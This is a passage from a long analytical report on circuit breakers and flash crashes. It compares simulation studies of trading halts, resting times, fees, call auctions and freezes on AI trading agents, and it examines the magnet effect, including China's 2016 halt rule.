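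The same traders then help the price recover. A big drop exceeds nearly everyone's threshold, so many fast traders enter the market at once. Because so many of them choose at random whether to buy or sell, buyers and sellers roughly balance, and their orders refill both sides of the book. They also withdraw old orders quickly, so the prices on offer soon reflect current conditions rather than those of the crash.

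This dual role explains why the timing of a halt matters so much. Jacob Leal and Napoletano tested two versions, both with a 5 per cent threshold and a five-minute stop. In the first, trading stops after the trade that breaks the threshold goes through. This can't prevent a crash because the price has already dropped. The average crash lasted 13.3 minutes instead of 7.1. If each crash triggered one halt, the halt accounts for five of the 6.2 extra minutes and slower recovery for the rest (derived). Volatility fell from 0.016 to 0.010. They call this effect negligible, but the difference is more than twice its standard error, so it was probably real.

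In the second version, the exchange calculates the price at which the next trades would occur and halts trading before they happen if that price is beyond the threshold. There were no flash crashes, and volatility fell to 0.005. The drop in volatility is better evidence that the rule steadied the market than the absence of crashes is, because the halt blocks price moves of the same size that the researchers used to define a crash.

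Only the halt before the trade gives a person time to prevent the drop, because in the other version the drop happens before the halt. The person would have five minutes (derived), which would be enough about half the time in the earlier example, where the median response took 300 seconds.

### Slowing the fast traders down

An exchange can also leave trading open and restrain only the fast traders. A minimum resting time prevents traders from cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a set period. A cancellation fee makes traders pay to withdraw an order, and a transaction tax makes them pay to complete a trade. There is little real-world evidence on resting times. Jacob Leal and Napoletano mention only two cases and doubt that either is very informative. A platform run by the broker ICAP had a minimum life for quotes from 2009, and the Istanbul Stock Exchange banned cancellations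 until 2011.

The next table gives their simulation results. The last column is the number of crashes multiplied by their average length, so it is approximate.

| Rule | Volatility | Crashes per run | Average length of a crash | Total time in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 4.6 | 7.1 min | 33 min |
| Halt after a 5% move | 0.010 | 4.6 (unchanged by design) | 13.3 min | 62 min |
| Halt before a 5% move | 0.005 | 0 | – | 0 |
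| Resting time of 3 minutes | 0.005 | 1.6 | 10.5 min | 16 min |
| Resting time of 15 minutes | 0.003 | 1.0 | 13.0 min | 13 min |
| Resting time of 20 minutes | 0.007 | 1.0 | 26.3 min | 26 min |
| Resting time of 40 minutes | 0.002 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cancellation fee of 0.01% | 0.006 | 2.2 | 17.1 min | 38 min |
| Cancellation fee of 0.1% | 0.006 | 1.8 | 9.3 min | 16 min |
| Transaction tax of 0.5% | 0.009 | 2.7 | 8.1 min | 22 min |
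| Transaction tax of 10% | 0.004 | 1.4 | 11.3 min | 16 min |

Jacob Leal and Napoletano describe a trade-off between stability and resilience. Rules that make crashes rarer also make the crashes that still happen last longer, because orders that fast traders placed during the crash stay in the order book and hold the price down. An earlier version of the model, in *Rock around the Clock* (2014), produced the same pattern when fast traders cancelled fewer orders.

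The trade-off looks milder when measured by the total time the market spends in crashes. Most of these rules reduce that time, some by half or more, but the halt after the trade nearly doubles it and the smallest fee raises it slightly. An exchange that cares about how many minutes prices are wrong would probably accept fewer, longer crashes. A fund that has to sell at a particular moment might not, since a 26-minute crash is much harder to wait out than a 7-minute one.

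These figures are less reliable than they look. In some settings, the average number of crashes is exactly 1 with no variation, which suggests that the averages may leave out runs without a crash. If so, the true improvement is larger. The resting-time experiment also changes two things at once, because fast traders can't cancel their orders early and those orders also take longer to expire. The model's shortest unit of time is a minute, so it can't test resting times of a few milliseconds or seconds.

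The cancellation fee keeps more orders in the book, because a fast trader cancels only when the expected loss from leaving an order there is larger than the fee. The tax has the opposite effect, since fast traders withdraw any order whose expected profit doesn't cover it. The tax eliminated crashes only at 50 per cent, when it had practically driven the fast traders out of the market.

A tax on cancelled orders worked less well in another artificial market, described in *Time to Slow Down for High‐Frequency Trading?*. It hardly reduced fast trading, but it increased volatility and made it harder to trade without moving the price. The effect of such charges seems to depend heavily on what the modeller assumes fast traders do, so it would be unwise to adopt one based on a single simulation.

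### Collecting orders and matching them together

In *Market microstructure design and flash crashes*, Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott (2013) compared minimum resting times, temporary market shutdowns and a switch to call auctions. In a call auction, the exchange collects orders for a set period and then matches them at the single price at which the most shares can change hands. They first did this work for Foresight, a UK government project on computer trading.

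*Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, a Foresight report by Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott, simulates a market whose traders have no strategies. In most runs, an average of 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders arrive each second at random prices between 1 and 100, so the price tends to stay around 50. After 150 seconds, a sell order for 1,000 units uses up most of the waiting buy orders, and the price falls to a low of about 14 to 17.

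The price bounced back almost at once, and most of the further low trades happened within the next second or so. The order book took much longer to recover, so the market was still unusually vulnerable to another large sale after the price looked normal. The measure of recovery was the price of the hundredth-best buy order, which shows how far the price would drop if somebody sold another 100 units. That price took about 140 seconds to return to normal in the ordinary market and about 75 seconds in a market that held a call auction every second.

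Call auctions help by preserving buy orders far below the market price, which would cushion a further fall. In continuous trading, a seller who arrives at a bad moment may trade against one of these orders and use it up. An auction instead matches the buyers offering the most with the sellers asking the least.

Call auctions kept their advantage when buyers became scarce. In the Foresight report, Brewer and colleagues cut the arrival rate of buyers by 90 per cent after the crash and let it recover gradually. The buying side of the book began to recover about 15 seconds after the crash with call auctions and about 40 seconds without them (derived from their timeline). They used the same list of random orders in both markets but do not report how much the result would vary with another list, so the 25-second gap is only a rough indication.

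Shutting the market worked less well, and the details mattered:

- If the exchange refuses all orders for 10 seconds and keeps the old book, trading resumes with the buying side still depleted, and the imbalance takes a minute or two to disappear.
- If it also clears the book, the two sides are balanced when trading resumes, but both are empty.
- If it collects orders during the stop and matches them in one auction, the book refills, although continuous trading then starts using up the distant orders again.
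- A series of auctions allows the book to build up more of a cushion before ordinary trading resumes.

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was of the third kind. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates an exchange with a similar rule, which starts a five-second auction whenever a price falls by 1.3 per cent in one second. Mizuta and Yagi's halt is closer to the first kind because it blocks new orders altogether. Their halt only had to last longer than the mistaken orders, whereas in Brewer and colleagues' market the large sale was already over and the market needed new buyers.

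According to the theory in *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), an exchange would have to collect orders for between five minutes and an hour before each auction to noticeably reduce the price impact of a sale worth 1 to 10 per cent of a day's trading. Auctions every second would reduce it very little. The theory concerns how far a large sale moves the price, whereas the 75-second recovery in the simulation measured how fast the book refilled afterwards, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Auctions every five minutes would also give a person time to read the news and change an order, while only computers could make use of auctions every second.

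Brewer and colleagues were unenthusiastic about minimum resting times, which stop traders from cancelling orders quickly. Their market did become unstable as a growing share of traders switched to orders that lasted a thousandth of a second. Trading slowed, and prices spread towards the extremes of 1 and 100. However, fast traders who repeatedly offered to buy at 48 and sell at 52 did no noticeable harm. Banning quick cancellations narrowed the bid-ask spread and may have slightly sped up recovery, whereas Jacob Leal and Napoletano found that it delayed recovery. The difference probably comes from the orders left in the book. Many of those orders reflect crash prices in Jacob Leal and Napoletano's market, but the random traders in Brewer and colleagues' market don't react to the crash.

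The Foresight report recommends against minimum resting times. It favours call auctions when a sudden fall could cause lasting disruption, but argues that the market will usually stabilise without help. It also tests a case where the share really is worth less. In that run, traders' valuations dropped, fewer buyers arrived, and the price had to settle near 30. A large sale sped up this adjustment by clearing out old buy orders whose prices were now too high. A halt or a switch to auctions at that moment would have protected a price that was too high, and it is hard to tell in the first few seconds whether a sudden fall reflects a real loss of value.

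### Traders who never learn about the rule

None of these traders acts differently because a halt is close. Mizuta and Yagi's traders respond to falling prices, but their weights are fixed, and they place the same kinds of orders whether the trigger is 10 points away or 1,000. Jacob Leal and Napoletano's traders are more flexible, since the slow ones change strategy after losses and the fast ones consider fees and taxes when deciding whether to cancel orders. Brewer and colleagues deliberately keep order flow the same under every rule, and they warn that traders' own reactions could alter the results.

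Assuming that traders behave the same with or without a halt probably makes halts look more effective than they are, because it leaves out the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt begins. It could also understate the benefits of halts if knowing that one is possible keeps traders calmer. A model with fixed behaviour can't show which effect is larger, and traders run by language models may behave differently again.

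None of the three studies simulates a person deciding whether to intervene, though a few other models come closer. In *Simulation of high-frequency trading risks and regulatory strategies in China's financial market*, Jian, Yin and Li (2026) give their simulated regulator a response delay of 2.1 hours, so even a 15-minute halt would end long before the regulator acted. But the delay is fixed, while real people's response times vary.

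In *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model rather than a person chooses how to intervene in a simulated crash, either by forcing indebted traders to reduce their holdings or by posting a standing offer to buy. In 24 simulated markets, letting one model first run experiments on a copy of the market reduced the average cost of its wrong choices by 57 per cent. The study didn't test halts. The model also chooses before the crash begins, and the market doesn't move while it deliberates, so the experiment measures how good the decision is but not whether it would have come in time.

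## What changes when the simulated traders are AI agents?

AI trading agents are programs in which a language model reads prices and news and places orders. Many of them can sell for the same reason within a few minutes. In simulation, the resulting price fall does not trigger the five-minute pause that US exchanges use for single stocks. A freeze that reacts to much smaller price moves stops the agents from making the fall worse, but it also interrupts a lot of ordinary trading.

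Most of this evidence comes from one experiment, which Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena describe in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that could stop trading without first waiting for a language model to reason. One popular design takes about four minutes to reach a decision. They then built an artificial market to test how much a faster way to stop trading would help.

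### From measured decisions to a simulated market

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade: gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini from here on). They showed each model 108 market snapshots and repeated each snapshot three times. Each snapshot gave a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, which the investor had either just bought or was holding at a 3 per cent loss. Half also included an unconfirmed headline with bad news about the company.

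After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole holding. The models differed more when they saw only a falling price. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold 89 per cent of the time when the price had dropped 6 per cent in five minutes and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the shares were new, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

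The researchers turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to up to 800 simulated agents with 300 shares each. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, at its own moment within that cycle. The market runs for one hour in one-second steps, and the share's true value stays at $100. When the price is below $100, value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. The researchers ran each setting with the same 50 random seeds.

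Those numbers lead to a rough formula. A steady seller pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

Fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The experiment uses three shocks, all starting ten minutes into the hour. The first is the false headline, which lowers the price by only 0.1 per cent if there are no agents. The second is a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 shares a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the measured fall was 2.6 per cent. The third and largest is a crash that the agents don't start, in which 220,000 shares are sold over five minutes. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the measured fall was 9.2 per cent, about the size of the fall in 2010.

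The agents push the price down further than either sale would suggest, because they sell faster. A group of 400 agents holds 120,000 shares, the same number as in the ten-minute sale. About 14 in 15 agents see the headline, and if they all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell about 467 shares a second. At that rate the formula gives a fall of 5.8 per cent, but the measured average was 9.6 per cent. The extra fall probably comes from orders that happen to arrive close together, since a sale in this market can move the price as much as five times as far once prices become volatile.

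### The exchange pause and the freeze

Wang and Saxena compared several rules. The exchange pause is a simplified Limit Up-Limit Down, with the usual 5 per cent band around a five-minute average price. The freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, while everyone else keeps trading. A loss limit stops any agent that has lost 3 per cent of a full holding. The last rule lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

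The table gives the average of the deepest falls, in per cent, with 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek. All the figures are measured.

| Rule | False headline | Ten-minute sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no rule | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Loss limit for each agent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Ten-minute freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
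| Second source for headlines | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |

The effects were largest with DeepSeek. With Gemini, the agents deepened the outside crash only to 10.8 per cent, and with Luna they didn't deepen it at all. But the false headline produced nearly the same fall with all three models, and the freeze cut it to 1.1 per cent each time.

The exchange pause never started in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered groups of 200 and 400 agents and all three models. This is because the reference price moves. To simplify, suppose the price falls at a constant rate from $100 to $91.80 over four minutes. By the end, the five-minute average has dropped to about $96.70, which puts the lower edge of the band at about $91.90. The price reaches that edge only about ten seconds before the selling ends, and a pause requires 15 seconds there. Had the reference stayed at $100, the price would have crossed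 the 5 per cent line after about two and a half minutes. Had the same fall taken one minute, the price would have hit even the moving band after about 40 seconds. (These timings are derived.)

So the rule catches a fast fall but misses a slower one of the same size, much as Mizuta and Yagi's halt missed falls too slow for its time window. The band blocked the lowest prices, which probably explains why the fall was 8.2 per cent instead of 9.6. But it gave nobody time to intervene, because trading never stopped.

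In the outside crash, trading paused about twice per run. The large sale stopped during each pause, but the agents' orders waited in a queue. The pauses reduced the agents' contribution to the fall from 8.1 percentage points to 3.7 (derived), and the freeze removed it. Neither rule reduced the original 9.2 per cent fall, so freezing AI agents can stop them from adding to a crash but does not protect against crashes in general.

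The freeze has such a large effect because it starts very early. It begins when the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times its usual variation over that period. Based on the noise in the model, that threshold is at most about 23 cents on a $100 share. One agent selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions, so two such sales close together can trigger the freeze (both derived).

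Both large sales also end before the freeze does, because neither lasts more than ten minutes and the ten-minute freeze starts after the selling begins. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a seller kept going for half an hour and the agents returned partway through.

### How much time the freeze buys

The ten minutes could give people time to make decisions, but no person does anything in this experiment. The measured benefit comes entirely from keeping the agents out of the market.

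We can still estimate how a freeze would affect a person's chance of acting in time. After the false headline, the agents finish selling within about four minutes of their first orders, so someone who notices the first price drop has at most four minutes without the freeze. If the agents carried on selling afterwards, a ten-minute freeze would raise this to about fourteen. With the response times in the earlier example (a median of five minutes and a sigma of 0.6), the chance of acting in time would rise from just over a third to about 96 per cent. All of these figures are derived, and they assume that the person has a useful action available, such as switching off the agents or correcting the headline.

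The person might also start earlier. In one run that Wang and Saxena plot, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, because the agents were still deciding. Somebody who knew that the headline was false could have used that time, but somebody watching only the price would have seen no change.

### False halts and forced sales

In a calm hour with no shock, the freeze triggered an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Luna's agents don't trade in calm conditions, so they can't trigger it. If every freeze runs its full length, the DeepSeek and Gemini agents can't trade for 6 to 24 minutes of each calm hour. At these rates, a six-and-a-half-hour trading day would have about 4 to 16 false halts in a single stock (derived), compared with about 43 exchange pauses across the whole US market.

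A false halt here does less harm than a false exchange pause, because other traders can carry on. False halts also became less frequent when Wang and Saxena raised the trigger from three times the usual variation to five, dropping to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the individual loss limits also in place, price falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents. That looks like a good trade-off for DeepSeek, but Gemini's 1.5 interruptions an hour would still annoy anyone paying for the agent.

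The action an automatic rule takes matters even more than when it triggers. The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading without selling its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss order that sells at the same 3 per cent loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, as each round of forced sales pushed more agents over their limits. The freeze couldn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. An investor who owned the only such agent in the market might reasonably want the stop-loss, but the rule works very badly when hundreds of agents use it.

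Wang and Saxena also tested the case Brewer and colleagues raised, in which the share really is worth less, by lowering its true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of that value. The freeze left the value traders free to sell, so it didn't keep the price at the old level. But the test favours the controls, because the value traders in this model know exactly what the share is worth, and no real trader does.

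### How far to trust the numbers

Each probability comes from only nine answers per market state. When the researchers redrew those answers at random 30 times, the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent. Other results varied far more. The share of ten-minute sales that 800 Gemini agents turned into a crash (a fall of at least 5 per cent) ranged from none to all.

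The fixed probabilities seem to be a fair substitute for the models. In a check with more than 10,000 live calls, Luna made every decision that followed the headline based on the current simulated price. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same number as with the fixed probabilities.

The simulated market is a bigger worry because it calculates prices from a formula and has no order book, which Choi and Choi consider necessary for studying flash crashes. It also represents a thinly traded stock. Crashing a deeper market takes more agents, though not an impossible number. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every headline run. That is about 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, although they would all have to trade the same stock using the same model.

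### When the mix of strategies evolves

Wang and Saxena's agents keep the same habits for the whole hour. In CrashGym, Lu and colleagues let part of the market adapt during the crash. One simulated trader chooses between two strategies. The first buys below the share's true value and sells above it, and the second sells more than it buys whatever the price. After each step, the program checks how much each strategy would have earned on a copy of the market, then shifts the trader towards the better one:

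New share of a strategy ∝ old share × (1 + 0.001 × (its profit − the lower of the two profits))

Such adaptation could in principle change which intervention works best. For example, forcing indebted traders to sell early changes prices, which affects how much each strategy earns or loses and therefore what the adaptive trader does next.

Letting strategies evolve in a test market did not improve the choice between interventions. Lu and colleagues gave a simple program the full results of both interventions (the forced sale and a standing offer to buy) in the test market and let it choose one for a separate market where strategies evolved. It chose correctly 47 times out of 48 when the test market had a fixed mix of strategies, and 46 times when the mix evolved. Luna, choosing from summaries of its own experiments, also did no better with the evolving version. This suggests a simulation with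 a fixed mix can be good enough for choosing between these two interventions.

That result is weak evidence about halts, because the adaptation lasted only 88 steps and one of the two strategies ignored prices. A halt would change both when the strategies can trade and what they earn, so it might well rank differently in an evolving market.

CrashGym also provides evidence on whether a program could use the ten minutes instead of a person. The average loss from Luna's wrong choices fell from 8.9 points to 3.8 when Luna ran experiments. In a control condition, where every experiment returned the same result from an unrelated market, the loss fell to 6.5. Nearly half of the improvement may therefore have come from general information about crashes or from the extra steps of reasoning, although with 24 markets the split is uncertain. An AI overseer that experiments during a freeze might make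 better decisions, but the benefit of experimenting on the right market is probably smaller than the full 5.1-point drop.

### Proposals for slowing AI agents

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented this as an idea to explore in simulations, not as a plan.

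Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, returned to the subject in a November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

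Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee is also concerned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The danger is not yet widespread. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, 46 per cent of responding firms used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy.

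**Tiered circuit breakers** would apply mild restrictions first and stronger ones if the trouble continued or spread. Wang and Saxena recommend separate limits for a single holding, a trading strategy and a whole portfolio, but they simulated only part of this by combining the freeze with individual loss limits. Average falls were the same as with the freeze alone, so the loss limits were mainly a backup. They also recommend that agents resist reacting to brief price spikes, but their simulated freeze has one trigger and one length, with no milder stage before it.

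**Mandatory transaction delays** would make agents wait before an order takes effect. Wang and Saxena didn't test this directly, but they varied how often the agents decide, which gives some idea of what slower trading would do. The table shows results for agents that trade like DeepSeek. The first two columns of results give the share of headline runs that crashed, and the last gives the average deepest fall in the outside crash.

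| Time between an agent's decisions | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| 240 seconds | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| 60 to 600 seconds, different for each agent | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Slower agents deepen the outside crash less, because they have fewer chances to react to one another's sales while it lasts. After the headline, though, slowing all agents equally achieved little. Giving them cycles of different lengths helped more, cutting the share of runs in which 400 agents crashed the market from 100 to 13 per cent. By the formula above, the same sales would lower the price by only about 2.3 per cent (derived) if they were spread evenly over ten minutes. But 600 agents with different cycles still crashed the market in 97 per cent of runs.

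A regulator who wanted this benefit would therefore do better to require random delays than a fixed one. If every order waited four minutes, the same wave of selling would arrive four minutes later. That could still give people useful time to intervene, but only if someone could see and cancel the waiting orders. Otherwise, people watching the price would have no warning until the wave arrived.

**Graduated throttling** would lower the number or size of an agent's orders in steps as conditions worsened. Neither Wang and Saxena nor Lu and colleagues tested this. In the closest test, agents divided each sale into smaller orders over one 240-second cycle. With four orders instead of one, 200 agents no longer crashed the market after the headline, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash to 11.2 per cent instead of 17.3 per cent. With 400 or more agents, the headline still crashed the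 market every time. A strict throttle would reduce the total that agents sell within the four minutes, but dividing orders does not.

Any rule regulators choose has to cover most of the agents. Wang and Saxena gave the freeze to all of them. If only half of 400 DeepSeek agents had it, the other 200 could still sell, and a group of that size crashed the market on its own in 92 per cent of headline runs. An exchange could solve this by applying the rule to every order from an AI agent, if it could identify those orders.

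Some markets have no central exchange to halt trading. Adrian (2026) told the European Central Bank's annual forum that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where fast automated trading could spread. Agents with a built-in freeze would still have it in these markets, but a reliable price would be needed to trigger it, and assets that seldom trade often don't have one.

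The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are building a simulator that could test more of these ideas. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers and find out what makes their decisions more alike. BIS's project summary, also titled *Project Logos*, lists studying behaviour under stress and possible interventions as further aims. Portfolio managers usually change their holdings over days or weeks, so the simulator may be better suited to studying delays of hours than pauses of five or ten minutes.

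## Do traders act early because they expect a halt?

Some traders sell early when they expect a halt, which uses up part of the time the halt should have provided. The evidence for this magnet effect is strongest for halts that can close a whole market for the day. The largest study discussed here found no such effect for short pauses in a single share.

### How a rush starts

Suppose trading stops when an index is 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and the index is down 6 per cent. An investor who needs cash by the evening had planned to sell a little at a time, because one large sale would push the price down. A halt might now prevent the later sales, so the investor sells everything at once, and the index falls to 6.2 per cent below the close. Because the halt is now closer, a second investor who had been less worried sells too, and the index falls to 6.5 per cent below. Neither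 investor has learned anything new about the companies, and each decision is sensible on its own, but together the sales bring the halt that both wanted to avoid closer.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, trace the idea that traders act early when they expect a halt to economists writing soon after the 1987 crash. At about the same time, supporters of halts predicted that a barrier would instead steady prices by discouraging panic and speculation. Thirty years of data haven't settled which prediction is right.

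A rush shortens the time before the halt, which has to come off the time bought:

Time bought = length of the halt − (normal time to reach the threshold − time to reach it with the rush)

In an invented example, the first usable warning comes when the index is down 5 per cent, the harm becomes irreversible at 10 per cent, and the index is falling by 0.1 percentage points a minute. Without a halt, people have 50 minutes to intervene. A 15-minute halt at 7 per cent raises this to 65 minutes if nobody sells early in anticipation of it. If early selling makes the fall from 5 to 7 per cent twice as fast, the halt adds only 5 minutes. If the fall is four times as fast, the halt adds no time. These figures assume that the index returns to its old pace after trading reopens. If the early sellers only brought forward sales they would have made anyway, the later part of the fall should be slower, and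 people would regain some of the lost time.

### An equilibrium model of the rush

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know the halt rule and plan around it. In this equilibrium model, the price at every moment is the one at which investors are willing to hold all the shares, given what they expect to happen next. The basic version appears in a draft of the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017).

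The model has one share, which stands for the whole stock market and pays a single dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend arrives continuously. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. One group is right, and the other becomes too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Whichever group is more optimistic at the time borrows from the other to buy more of the share. If the price falls by a set percentage from the opening price, the market closes for the rest of the day.

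Without a halt rule, the price is roughly an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth:

Price ≈ optimists' share of wealth × optimists' valuation + pessimists' share of wealth × pessimists' valuation

Suppose the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth and value the share at $100, while the pessimists value it at $90. The price is about $99.

Optimists who have borrowed can normally protect themselves by selling a little whenever the price drops. Once the market closes, they can't sell, and bad enough news could wipe them out. They have to repay all their loans by the time it closes, so they must sell shares to the pessimists, who won't pay more than $90. The price at closure therefore depends only on the pessimists, however little wealth they have. A $90 threshold would close the market in conditions where the share would still trade at $99 without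 the rule (calculated from the invented valuations).

The effect is larger when pessimists own less of the wealth, which surprised Chen and his co-authors. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the price without a rule would be about $95, and the prospect of closure would lower it by $5 instead of $9.

Optimists don't wait until the last moment. They reduce their borrowing as the price nears the threshold, with several consequences:

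- Volatility rises sharply, because each piece of news changes both the value of the share and the chance of being stuck with it.
- Returns become more negatively skewed, so large falls become more common relative to large rises.
- Trading activity jumps.
- The price becomes more likely to reach the threshold within a given time than it would be without the rule.

The last effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. The effect disappears when the price is just above the threshold, because the price would almost certainly have fallen that far anyway.

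The rule narrows the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps rarer. But it also makes prices more volatile during the day, which would not show up in a study that measures only the deepest fall.

The model also implies that price records from before a halt rule existed will understate how often the rule would trigger, because no one was rushing to trade before a halt. A regulator who relied on those records would probably set the threshold too tight.

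Whether a halt leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. In the basic version of the model, the market has no flaws for a halt to correct, so the halt does harm by preventing people from sharing risk. For example, it may stop somebody close to retirement from selling to somebody who can wait out a fall. In the published version, investors may also speculate on mistaken beliefs, and a halt can leave people better off overall if speculation is the stronger motive. Neither version includes a mistaken order that somebody could cancel during the halt, so the model represents the harm done by the rule much better than the benefit of giving people time.

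Mizuta and Yagi acknowledge that real traders may hurry to sell when an index nears the threshold for a halt. Their simulated traders can't do this because they follow fixed rules. To include this rush, a simulation would have to give its traders an estimate of the chance of a halt, count how often halts then occurred, and adjust the estimate until it matched that frequency.

Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes how Chen and his co-authors tested their predictions against trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold at each moment. As the market neared a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, returns became more negatively skewed and trading volume rose above normal.

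This fits the model, but falling markets tend to be turbulent even where no halt exists. The market-wide halt also triggered on only four days in those years, all in March 2020, so few observations can have come from very close to the threshold.

### Triggering on volatility instead of price

If traders rush because they can see a price threshold coming, triggering the halt by volatility instead might help. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt feed back into the price. With a price threshold, the price tended to move towards the threshold, as in Chen's model. The extra volatility was smaller when the halt depended on a set level of volatility.

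A likely reason is that selling always moves the price closer to a lower price threshold, whereas volatility can subside while the price stays low. With a volatility trigger, the index could lose 8 per cent over a day in small, orderly steps without anybody expecting a halt. Some of the rush remains, because frantic selling also raises volatility.

Lera and colleagues call their proposal a first step. It could miss a slow, steady fall that somebody might have been able to stop, as could a price trigger with a short time window. Chen also told Vereckey that a trigger based on price alone was probably a bad idea, and that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading. Under one older proposal in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, the trigger would be based on recent trading volume and bid-ask spreads, and the market would switch to an auction once it was triggered.

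### China's four-day experiment

China's main share index lost 45 per cent between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a rule for market-wide halts, which took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading reopened. On 7 January, it reached the two thresholds at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., and the session, including the halt, lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day. The market had lost more than 10 per cent of its value in four trading days.

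Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared trading in index futures during those four days with the ten trading days before (*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*). They counted jumps, which are sudden price moves too large for the usual volatility to explain. There were 13 in 2,700 one-minute intervals before the rule and 10 in 624 under it, so the rate rose from 0.48 to 1.60 per cent. The average size of a jump also grew, from 0.08 to 0.21 per cent.

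When the index moved one percentage point closer to the threshold, the chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points. (The one percentage point is derived from the researchers' own measure of distance.) Jian and colleagues found no such link when they repeated the test on a period in which the index fell far enough to trigger a halt but no halt rule existed. That comparison is the best evidence that the rule itself changed how people traded.

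Two other signs of a rush were missing. The price was no more likely to fall in the next minute when the index was close to the threshold, and ordinary volatility, with jumps removed, didn't rise significantly either. But the researchers calculated volatility over the previous 60 minutes, and the first halt on 7 January came only 12 minutes after the market opened. A short burst of volatility could easily go unnoticed in that average.

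The study also found that demand for immediate trades rose as a halt approached, with no matching change in the number of orders waiting to meet it. An investor who needs cash, as in the earlier example, would produce this pattern. But the main result depends on only ten jumps and two halts. The link with distance also wasn't statistically significant in futures on the SSE 50, an index of China's largest companies.

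According to Vereckey, Chen thinks China's threshold was too tight for such a volatile market. The second threshold probably made matters worse, because when trading reopened after the first halt, the index was only about two percentage points from a closure that would last until the next day. The table compares this with US halts. The times are measured, and the gaps between thresholds are calculated from the rules.

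| Episode | Length of first halt | Gap to next threshold | What the next threshold did | Trading time before the index reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 30 minutes | About 2.6 points | Ended the day early | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 15 minutes | 2 points | Ended the day | About 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 15 minutes | 2 points | Ended the day | About 1 minute |
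| US, four days in March 2020 | 15 minutes | 6 points | Another 15-minute halt | Never reached |

The 1997 and Chinese rules combined a narrow gap between the first halt and the next with a severe penalty, and the market closed early in all three cases. Under the 2020 rule, which had a wider gap and a milder penalty, the market stayed open. There are too few episodes to separate the effect of the rule from that of the news, but they suggest leaving a wide gap.

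### March 2020

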